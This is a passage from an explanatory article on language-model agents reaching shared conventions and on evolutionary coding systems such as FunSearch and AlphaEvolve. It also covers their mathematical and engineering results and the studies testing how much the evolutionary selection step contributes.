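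The second point is harder to answer. The prompt described a coordination game, and a model trained on text about such games might have learned that copying a successful choice works. The researchers also tried other wordings and random strings instead of letters, and again found biased agreement, but these prompts still described the same rewards. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that data leakage is an important concern but maintains that it doesn't rule out genuine group dynamics. Familiarity with the game could well explain why the agents agree, but it explains less convincingly why they settle on M rather than Q, since the rules favour neither letter.

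Later work suggests that the effect varies widely between models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) tested eleven word pairs in groups of 24. Groups of Llama agents almost always settled on the same word of a pair, while GPT groups showed only mild effects. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied opinions in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased, while the agents' own leanings mattered less. Tests on small groups might therefore underestimate how far larger groups can move from their members' individual preferences.

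### Who sets the goal, and who can read the code?

People influenced all of these codes, but at different points.

| | Self-organising map | Evolved cells | Naming game with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | A person chose the inputs and the update rule, with no correct answers | A person scored the final state of the ring | A person rewarded agreement between two agents |
| What nobody specified | Which unit stands for which input | The signals | Which letter wins |
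| Where the code is stored | In the units' weights | In moving boundaries, which the rule table produces | In each agent's record of recent games |
| Can an outsider read it? | Usually, by comparing weights with inputs | Only after filtering and testing | The letter is obvious, but the reason it won is not |

A map is the easiest of these to read because its weights are in the same units as its inputs. Researchers can also shade the grid by how much neighbouring weights differ, so that groups of similar inputs appear as light areas with dark borders. Maps are harder to read when each input has hundreds of numbers that mean little individually.

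Crutchfield and colleagues could decode the cells because the best rule used only three background patterns and a few types of boundary. A more accurate rule may be harder to decode. Andre, Bennett and Koza used genetic programming, with roughly 2,500 times as much computation, to find a rule that reached 82.8% accuracy on 149 cells. They describe it in Langdon's bibliography as using many different patterns and boundaries and an "intricate set of signals".

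## How does evolution work when a language model writes the mutations?

The genetic algorithm that found the signalling cells made random changes to its rule tables, as PushGP and AutoML-Zero did to their programs. An *evolutionary coding agent* keeps the population, the evaluator and selection, but a language model writes the changes, as GPT-4.1 mini did for the Core War programs. A model trained on human code has some of the prior knowledge that genetic programming lacked. It also makes mistakes that look plausible, so the evaluator still has to run every candidate.

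### One turn of the loop

In *online bin packing*, items arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each one into a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used this problem to test FunSearch, an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind.

A small version, with bins that hold 10 units, shows how the loop works. A person writes a program and marks the part that the model may edit, here with the comment lines that AlphaEvolve uses:

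```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def priority(item, space):
    return -space
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The rest of the program, called the *skeleton*, stays fixed. For each item, the skeleton calls `priority` for every bin with enough room, including an empty one, and chooses the bin with the highest result. Since `space` is the room left in a bin, this seed program always picks the fullest bin that the item fits in, a common rule called best fit.

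The person also writes the evaluator. In this example, it packs two lists of items (6, 3, 4, 7 and 2, 2, 2, 2) and counts the bins. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of scored programs, along with a few other good programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, adding instructions on how to propose changes.
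3. The model replies with an edit, which gives the exact lines to remove from the parent and the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The archive stores the program with its scores.

Suppose the model proposes two edits, one after the other:

| Program | Rule | List 1 | List 2 | Total bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Fullest bin that fits | 3 | 1 | 4 |
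| Edit 1 | A bin that the item fills exactly, otherwise the emptiest | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Edit 2 | Fullest bin that fits, but avoid leaving a gap of 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

On the first list, the seed puts the 3 on top of the 6 and leaves a gap that no later item can fill. Edit 1 avoids this but opens a new bin for every 2 on the second list. If the next prompt shows both programs with their scores on each list, the model has a good chance of seeing what each does well and writing something like edit 2:

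```
def priority(item, space):
    left = space - item
    if left == 1:
        return -100
    return -left
```

This serves the same purpose as crossover, although neither parent contains the branch that solves the problem. FunSearch prompts the model similarly. It takes two programs from the archive, sorts them by score, and names them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the first line of an empty `priority_v2`, which the model completes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs worked better than one, and that using more than two added little.

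AlphaEvolve's prompts can also contain equations, research papers and the output of earlier programs. The model can suggest instructions for future prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate archive. To save computing time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop weak candidates before running more demanding tests.

The score still needs to reward partial progress, as it did in Cramer's experiments. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. One asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other, and a score based on the distances between cylinders guided the search better than a count of how many touched.

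### Islands and niches

If an archive keeps only the highest-scoring programs, relatives of one successful program soon fill it. Every prompt then contains nearly the same code, and Gurkan and colleagues' mutation chains suggest that the model tends to repeat itself anyway. Researchers therefore design archives to preserve some variety.

Some systems divide the population into *islands* that evolve separately. In FunSearch, both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the new program returns to it. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A search that gets stuck on one island therefore doesn't hold back the others, and its computing time eventually goes to a better starting point. CodeEvolve, an open-source system described in *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção,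 Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), instead copies good programs to neighbouring islands. It never copies an island's best program, because that would make the islands more alike.

FunSearch also groups the programs on an island by their scores on each test input, so a hundred programs with identical results count as one *cluster*. It chooses cluster i, whose overall score is s_i, with probability

P_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ exp(s_j/T).

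The temperature T sets how strongly the system favours high scores. With two clusters that score 10 and 9, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and a 98% chance at T = 0.25. T falls as the island gains programs and then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between choosing weaker programs more often and concentrating on the best. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen, which also helps limit bloat.

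Another way to protect variety is a grid of *niches*, known as MAP-Elites. A person chooses some features other than the score and divides each into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell, and each cell keeps only its best program. Here is a grid with two lengths and two speeds, where a higher score is better:

| Program | Length | Speed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Fast | 60 | Fills an empty cell |
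| 2 | Long | Slow | 75 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Short | Fast | 72 | Replaces program 1 |
| 4 | Long | Fast | 55 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | Long | Slow | 74 | Rejected, because program 2 is better |
| 6 (an edit of 4) | Long | Fast | 80 | Replaces program 4 |

A plain list of the three best programs would have excluded program 4 immediately, so program 6 would never have existed. But the grid also discarded program 5, which was the second best at that point. The grid also depends on well-chosen features. If length and speed have nothing to do with how programs solve the problem, it preserves variety that doesn't help.

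Novikov and colleagues say only that AlphaEvolve's archive draws on island models and MAP-Elites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features that keep the archive varied.

### From virtual robots to whole files

Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced the approach in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). Their language model edited programs that built two-dimensional virtual robots, and a simulator measured how far each robot moved. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit this work with first showing that a language model and an automatic score can form a self-improvement loop.

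FunSearch applied the loop to open mathematical problems in 2023, and AlphaEvolve extended it to larger programs in 2025. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10 to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation of one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or accelerators |
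| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Results improve with stronger models |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Also background material and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The drop from millions of samples to thousands probably comes from both the stronger models and the fuller prompts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought FunSearch's model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional good idea. AlphaEvolve started with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. On a matrix multiplication task, Novikov and colleagues got worse results from AlphaEvolve when they removed the background material, used only a small model, or let the system edit only one function.

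The table describes typical use by the company that built both systems, not a controlled test on the same problems. Fewer samples don't necessarily mean less computation. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 computing hours on a single candidate, so 3,000 candidates could take 300,000 hours. A million FunSearch candidates at the 20-minute limit would take about 333,000 hours.

Only Google and its partners could run AlphaEvolve for most of its existence. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and the system became generally available in July 2026.

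### Answers, searches and general rules

The same loop can evolve quite different kinds of program for one problem. Suppose the task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to n so that no three are evenly spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are.

A program can output the answer directly. For n = 9, it might return 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, the most numbers possible. FunSearch worked like this, though its programs built their answers step by step. This approach suits problems whose best solutions follow a pattern, because a short program can describe a large regular object. But a language model takes far longer to write a program than a computer takes to check a set of numbers, so the search tests few candidates.

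In *search mode*, the evolved program searches for the answer itself. For example, it might start from the best set so far and spend 100 seconds swapping numbers in and out. Its score is the size of the best set it finds. One call to the model can lead to millions of quick trials. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode whenever they wanted a good construction and didn't need to understand how the program found it. Programs that make large changes tend to score best early in a run, while those that make small adjustments do better later, so the final answer often comes from a chain of different programs. The programs can be hard to interpret, but people can still check the answer.

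In *generaliser mode*, one program has to work for every n, and the evaluator tests it on many values. A program for the example could subtract 1 from each number, write the result in base 3, and keep the numbers without a digit 2. For n = 9, this leaves four numbers (1, 2, 4 and 5), one fewer than the best possible set has, but the rule gives a valid set for every n. If b lies halfway between a and c, then a + c = 2b. If all three have only the digits 0 and 1, then 2b has only 0s and 2s, and adding a and c never involves a carry. So a and c must match in every digit, which makes them the same number.

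Georgiev and colleagues found generaliser mode harder, but it produced some of the results that excited them most. It worked better when they showed the system earlier solutions only for small n. They think the restriction encourages more fundamental ideas. This is probably because the system can't copy answers it wasn't given, so it has to find the pattern.

### Which model, and whose advice?

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with a cheaper one on the problem of finding a function whose overlap with its shifted mirror image stays as low as possible. The 50 runs with the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the 20 runs with the strong one. But the strong model cost roughly 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written, so if the calls were equally long, the cheap model was 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. Beating the best published result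 with the cheap model cost a few dollars.

This was an easy problem with a fast evaluator. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, and its disadvantage in the number of calls needed tended to grow with difficulty.

Georgiev and colleagues report that runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one too, though they give no figures for how often this happened. They suggest that a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but different, which gives selection more variety to choose from. Assumpção and colleagues offer some support for using cheap models. With a small open model, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on two circle-packing problems at about a tenth of the cost of a set of leading commercial models.

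What people write in the prompt can matter more. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. In one experiment, they wanted small *Nikodym sets* in a finite plane of q² points, which are sets where every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets of that kind and eventually matched the stated size. For q = 10,201, that raises the number of omitted points from roughly 94,000 to 1,030,000, ignoring constant factors.

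They could give this hint because mathematicians had already found such sets. On an open problem, nobody knows the right target, so an expert would have to guess one or suggest a method.

Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem in a few hours or less. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference might come from the goals, since a mathematical inequality already defines what counts as better, while in other research, researchers may discover the important details only after seeing the first results.

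### Getting more from each attempt

Every candidate requires at least one call to the model and one evaluation, so several newer systems try to waste fewer candidates. Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI built ShinkaEvolve (2025) to do this. When choosing parents, it balances strong programs against less explored ones. It also compares new code with earlier candidates and rejects near-copies before the evaluator runs them. When several language models are available, it sends more requests to those whose edits have recently brought improvements. Lange and colleagues reported a record solution to a circle-packing problem after only 150 candidates.

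That figure doesn't show that ShinkaEvolve is more efficient in general. Assumpção and colleagues compared it with CodeEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, using the same model and number of evaluations. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems. They were testing their own system, but the comparison is fairer than one between published records.

SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (2025), alternates between searching for programs and training the language model on what the search produced. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, by contrast, the archive improves during a run while the model stays the same. SOAR works on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule.

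Most attempts at a hard puzzle fail, which would leave little to train on, so SOAR relabels failed attempts as solutions to other puzzles. Suppose a puzzle requires turning 1 2 3 into 3 2 1, and a program returns 2 3 1. The program is wrong for this puzzle but correct for one in which 1 2 3 becomes 2 3 1. SOAR adds this new puzzle and its solution to the training data. It also trains the model to repair faulty programs, and then starts another search with the improved model. SOAR solved 52% of the public test puzzles. Relabelling works here because any output grid can define a new puzzle. It would be less useful for a problem like bin packing, where a bad rule doesn't solve another useful problem.

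### Agents that test before they submit

In the systems described so far, the model normally writes a candidate in one reply and can't run it first. Newer systems replace the model with a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files, run code and read the output. NVIDIA's AVO uses such an agent to produce the variations, and its developers ran it for several days on code for the attention step of language models.

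*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the agent's own experiments contribute. Each island has one agent, which keeps the same conversation going throughout the search. Before submitting a candidate, the agent can write and run up to ten test scripts, but it can't see the evaluator's test cases. In a control version, the agent can edit and submit programs but can't run experiments.

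One task was bin packing with bins of 150 units and items between 20 and 100. The table shows the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, with the average cost of a run in brackets:

| Language model | AgenticEvolve | Control without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
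| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |

The control did no better than OpenEvolve overall, so a long conversation alone doesn't explain the improvement. AgenticEvolve's programs also did best on new test cases.

Peng and colleagues traced how one agent arrived at its first submission. It generated 400 lists of items, ran best fit on them, and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would eventually waste. Below 20, U(L) is simply L, and for larger values it was around 7 to 11. For an item of size s, the new rule picks the bin with the highest

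U(L) − U(L − s).

For example, an item of 35 could go into a bin with 50 units free or one with 90. If U is 9 for any value above 20, the first bin, which would have 15 units left, scores 9 − 15 = −6. The second, which would have 55 left, scores 9 − 9 = 0, so the rule chooses it, whereas best fit would choose the first. On the hidden lists, this submission cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

In five of six comparisons, covering bin packing and a factory scheduling task, AgenticEvolve matched OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 evaluations, while OpenEvolve had used up to 180. This count excludes the agents' own experiments. In bin packing, AgenticEvolve beat the control at equal cost with every model. In scheduling, the control led at first because it made cheap improvements while the agents were still experimenting. AgenticEvolve also beat OpenEvolve at equal cost with DeepSeek and Qwen,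 but did about the same with GLM. The agents had a description of how the hidden test cases were generated, so they could generate realistic ones themselves. Their experiments might be less informative on a problem without such a description.

In another test, the agents had direct access to the data and had to recover twelve equations from it. AgenticEvolve recovered the structure of eleven, the control six, and the genetic programming system PySR one. One equation contained a wave whose frequency the evaluator's fitting routine usually got wrong. The agents tried many frequencies in their own scripts and submitted the equation with the best value already filled in. AgenticEvolve needed 316 submissions for the twelve problems, and the control needed 3,988. The experiments roughly halved the total cost in this test. Peng and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so luck may account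 for part of the gap.

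## What have the language-model systems found, and how much is due to evolution?

The best-known results of these systems are mathematical objects, such as sets of points or lists of formulas, which people can check without trusting the program that found them. In an early example from 2023, FunSearch found a set of 512 points with no three on a line, in an eight-dimensional space where arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 3. The previous record was 496 points.

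### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of their 67 problems, beat it on several and fell short on some. Georgiev and Wagner work at Google DeepMind, while their co-authors Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano are university mathematicians. The team released code for some of the experiments so that others can repeat them.

The numerical improvements can be tiny. For example, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound for the *uncertainty inequality* from 0.3523 to 0.3521. This inequality limits how early a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into frequencies) can both stop changing sign. Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. They see the main advantage as having one system that can work through many problems without much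 expert supervision. AlphaEvolve did worst on problems where the score did not improve gradually as candidates got closer to a solution.

Some constructions were more useful as ideas than as records. AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets led Tao to write a new paper, and so did its constructions for the arithmetic Kakeya problem. In its own review of the system, Google DeepMind (2026) quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians can now quickly look for counterexamples to a proposed inequality, which makes it easier to find a proof. The company also says that AlphaEvolve has helped solve problems posed by Paul Erdős.

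### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical search program that found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1). Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. Anyone can verify the method by multiplying out its formulas.

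The words "in this setting" matter, because a method with 48 multiplications already existed for ordinary numbers. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd used the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices, this takes 8 products for the rows of the first matrix, 8 for the columns of the second, and 2 for each of the 16 results, or 48 in all. But the identity holds only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Order does matter when multiplying matrices, so Winograd's method doesn't work when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix instead of numbers.

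AlphaEvolve's method can be applied recursively, so the small reduction repeats at every level. Two 4,096×4,096 matrices can be divided into 4×4 grids of blocks six times in succession, so multiplying them takes 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer.

Mathematicians soon made the result more general. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system where it is possible to divide by 2, and it also counts the 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. For large matrices with n rows, the total number of operations is roughly

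(1 + 204/(48 − 16)) × n^2.792 ≈ 7.4 × n^2.792.

A standard form of Strassen's method needs 7 multiplications and 15 additions for a 2×2 product, which by the same calculation gives 6 × n^2.807 operations. The new method therefore needs fewer operations only when a matrix has more than about a million rows. Other variants in the 2026 paper have smaller constants, but the paper reports no measured gain in speed, so the result has so far mattered more for theory than for practical computing.

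### Ramsey numbers

The *Ramsey number* R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every network of n points contains either r points that are all connected to one another or s points with no connections between them. Five points connected in a ring contain neither three points that are all connected to one another nor three with no connections between them, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. If a network of n points avoids both patterns, R(r, s) is at least n + 1.

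Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for such networks. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, raised five bounds by one each. The current version adds four larger improvements:

| Ramsey number | Previous lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
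| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |
| R(4, 16) | 170 | 174 |
| R(4, 18) | 205 | 209 |
| R(4, 19) | 213 | 219 |
| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 |

A program's score is the number of points in its valid network, doubled if that number equals the record and quadrupled if it beats it. For R(3, 13), where the largest known network had 59 points, a program scores 58 for 58 points, 118 for 59 and 240 for 60. It can also submit a larger network that still contains some forbidden patterns, and it earns up to 0.5 more for having few of them. This bonus rewards programs for getting close, but it is always less than the gain from adding a point to the valid network.

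Nagda and colleagues are affiliated with Google, but they published the nine networks and the search programs, so others can check them. AlphaEvolve also matched the exact value in every case where mathematicians know it. In two of the smallest cases, R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), the language model reproduced the known network from memory, and the researchers left those programs out of their analysis.

Much of the mathematics in the evolved programs was familiar. For R(4, 13), the search started from the same algebraic structure that earlier researchers had used, but then improved the network in a different way. The programs often chained several search methods, and some combinations seem to be new. Each program appeared to work only for its own Ramsey number.

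Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252*, beat one of the records within months, raising the lower bound from 237 to 252. Yu's network has 251 points in a ring, and two points are connected if the distance between them around the ring is one of 32 chosen values. To choose those values, Yu adapted a construction that had worked for R(4, 22) and then ran a random search among the candidates it suggested. The final check that no 20 points are all unconnected to one another took about 1.5 seconds on a desktop computer.

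AlphaEvolve's program for R(4, 20) also started from ring networks of this kind, so the much better solution it missed was in a family it was already using. Setting a new record depends partly on how hard others have tried to beat the old one, so a record can be a real discovery and still be far from the best that a person with a good idea could find.

### Google's own computers

Google's industrial results are harder to check because the company measures them on its own systems. The best known concerns a version of the bin-packing problem in which a scheduler assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs both processor capacity and memory, and if a machine runs out of one, whatever is left of the other goes to waste.

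Suppose a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and the scheduler prefers the highest score. If the job would take half of each on machine A, A scores −3. If it would take a quarter of the free processor capacity and all the free memory on machine B, B scores −5.5. The rule therefore picks A. On B, the job would leave three quarters of the free processor capacity with no memory to go with it.

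Novikov and colleagues report that this rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. They say that measurements taken after Google introduced the rule agreed with their simulations, but outsiders can't repeat those measurements. Since AlphaEvolve's general release, customers have been able to test it on their own problems, but this doesn't verify Google's figure.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives more detail about Google's encryption code, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. In runs of up to 24 hours on 100 of Google's TPU chips, AlphaEvolve cut the time for one central operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds. Two operations in another encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The baselines were reasonably strong, because the starting programs were libraries that experts had already optimised.

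Most of the larger gain came from three changes. One made a loop reuse data it had been loading repeatedly, and another split a large table in two so that the chip could load data while it was computing. The biggest removed an unnecessary format conversion, since the numbers were between 0 and 255 and the original format could already represent them. These are ordinary engineering techniques, and the prompts had asked for improvements to the implementation, not for new algorithms. The search was valuable because it found which techniques worked on a chip whose behaviour is hard to predict from the source code.

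### What changes during a run?

When a system sets a record, the result alone doesn't show whether the model invented a new method, adjusted the constants in an old one, or remembered something from its training data. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* using complete logs of 121 runs, which they published as the EvoTrace dataset.

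The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks, six of them mathematical and ten from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 iterations. Together they produced 10,672 different programs, but few of these contributed directly to the results. The path from the starting program to the best one was typically six edits long in mathematics and four in the contests. In a typical contest run, the best score first appeared about halfway through.

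A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and many edits belonged to more than one. A researcher labelled 200 of them without seeing the model's labels, and their labels agreed well overall. Adjusting constants was the most common type, but other types were more likely to improve a program. The odds ratio for raising the score was 1.55 for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm and 1.61 for edits that made the same computation more efficient. If other edits succeeded 20% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.55 would correspond to a success rate of about 28%.

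Adding or removing an outside software library had the highest ratio, 3.58. This figure is less reliable because it comes from only 104 edits, and because this was the only type of edit for which the model's labels agreed poorly with the researcher's.

These ratios support the view that the systems do more than adjust numbers. But edits that adjusted constants also mattered for the final results. They were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score in a run as among all edits. The two measures can differ because an edit can improve a poor parent without coming close to the run's best program.

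Pelleriti and colleagues also found that the systems kept bringing back old code. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines repeated lines that an ancestor of the program had already lost. In one run, the model deleted the line

```
cooling_rate = 0.99992
```

and replaced the value with 0.99988. Within five iterations the old line was back. The model deleted it again and later restored it once more. The share of recycled lines increased over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 cases.

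The main text describes the 30% as exact repetitions, but an appendix says the figure also includes lines in which only the numbers differ and changes to comments or spacing. Exact repetitions are therefore probably less common. Restoring a line can also be sensible if deleting it was a mistake, and programmers do this too. Without a comparison with human programmers, it is hard to say how much of the recycling is waste.

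### Tuning instead of evolving

If the later part of a run mostly adjusts constants, a standard tuning method might do the same job with less computation. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this by taking programs from the middle of runs and keeping their structure fixed. A language model picked up to eight constants in each program and suggested a range for each constant. *Bayesian optimisation* then tried 24 combinations of values. It chose the first eight at random and used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the other 16.

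This tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers also compared the tuned program with the best one from the full run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13 cases. In the most extreme case, a problem about placing points so that they form no small triangles, the full run scored 0.521 and the tuned program scored 0.886.

This is good evidence that many of these runs spent their later iterations inefficiently. It doesn't show that tuning can replace evolution, because evolution had produced the programs that the researchers tuned. Evolution seems to have found a workable structure early and then set its constants poorly. A system could use the language model to find the structure and a method that needs less compute to set the constants.

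The short runs also limit what we can conclude about larger systems. AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of samples, and a structural breakthrough might come long after the hundredth. However, the amount of recycled code was still rising when the EvoTrace runs ended, so longer runs with the same settings might become more repetitive.

Another test measured how much depended on luck. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 edits that had set a new best score and gave a model the prompt for each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its programs typically reached 76% of the original score. That figure is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement, so their conclusion that most of the gain is reproducible is too strong. If an edit raised the score from 90 to 100, a new attempt that scored 76 would have reproduced none of the gain.

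### Does selection help?

A more direct test is to remove selection and see whether the results get worse. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, and in each one the model writes new programs after seeing a random sample of those from the previous round that ran without errors. This method uses scores only to pick the best program at the end.

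The researchers used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave each method $20 per problem. All the methods used models from the Gemini 2.5 family and the same prompts, with little expert advice. AlphaEvolve wasn't available to them, so its published results are included only for reference. Here are six of the nine problems:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Separate programs | Rounds |
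|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

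The method with rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and separate programs did so on four. The method with rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so another run could have changed some of the comparisons. Two of the researchers had links to Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

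The simple methods also did well on other tasks. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, the method with rounds beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on six. Gideoni and colleagues also cite later work on mathematical proof search, in which a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

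The largest exception in the table is the kissing number, the maximum number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while the methods with a $20 budget didn't get past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had far more computation and more expert knowledge, so we can't tell from these results which of these made the difference.

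Novikov and colleagues ran an experiment that better isolates the effect of evolution. In one version of AlphaEvolve, the model always received the original starting program instead of its best successors. This version did worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The result is compatible with the success of the simple method with rounds, because that method also lets the model build on earlier programs. The two experiments suggest that building on earlier work can matter a good deal, while elaborate rules for choosing parents often add little.

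The prompt people write before the search starts can matter more than either. Gideoni and colleagues varied the prompt for the circle-packing problem, on which ShinkaEvolve had set its record. The default prompt states the best known result and offers suggestions, such as using circles of different sizes and placing some in the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its record score in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but Georgiev and colleagues reported similar benefits from expert advice.

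On the original uncertainty problem, every method had lowered the bound by 0.0002 and stopped at 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. All three methods they ran on the new version reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. None of the systems had found this reformulation, because they can change only the program, not the problem defined by the evaluator.

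### The same ideas again

Language models may also produce too little variety for selection to act on. In Gurkan and colleagues' mutation chains, a typical chain from a language model contained only about 10 different program structures, not counting differences such as whether a simulated robot turned left or right. Ordinary subtree mutation, starting from the same programs, produced about 143.

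The amount of variety depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Chains averaged 140 structures when the model was asked for "exploratory modifications", almost as many as with random mutation, but only 1.7 when it was asked for "a small mutation". The model may simply have been following its instructions, but prompts with similar meanings could also produce very different amounts of variety.

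The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in a whole chain, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, with reasoning on, produced a new program at nearly every step and up to 225 structures. The two models that were tested both with and without reasoning produced more varied programs with it. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once, and the programs were written in a tiny language for controlling a robot on a grid. Models may behave differently in Python, of which they have seen far more examples. More structures don't necessarily mean better programs, since random mutation creates much useless variety.

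EvoTrace suggests that repetition also occurs in ordinary programming languages, even when selection is active. The format of the edits seems to affect how much occurs. On one contest problem, 20% of the lines a model changed were deleted lines reused with different numbers when it wrote edits, compared with 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program.

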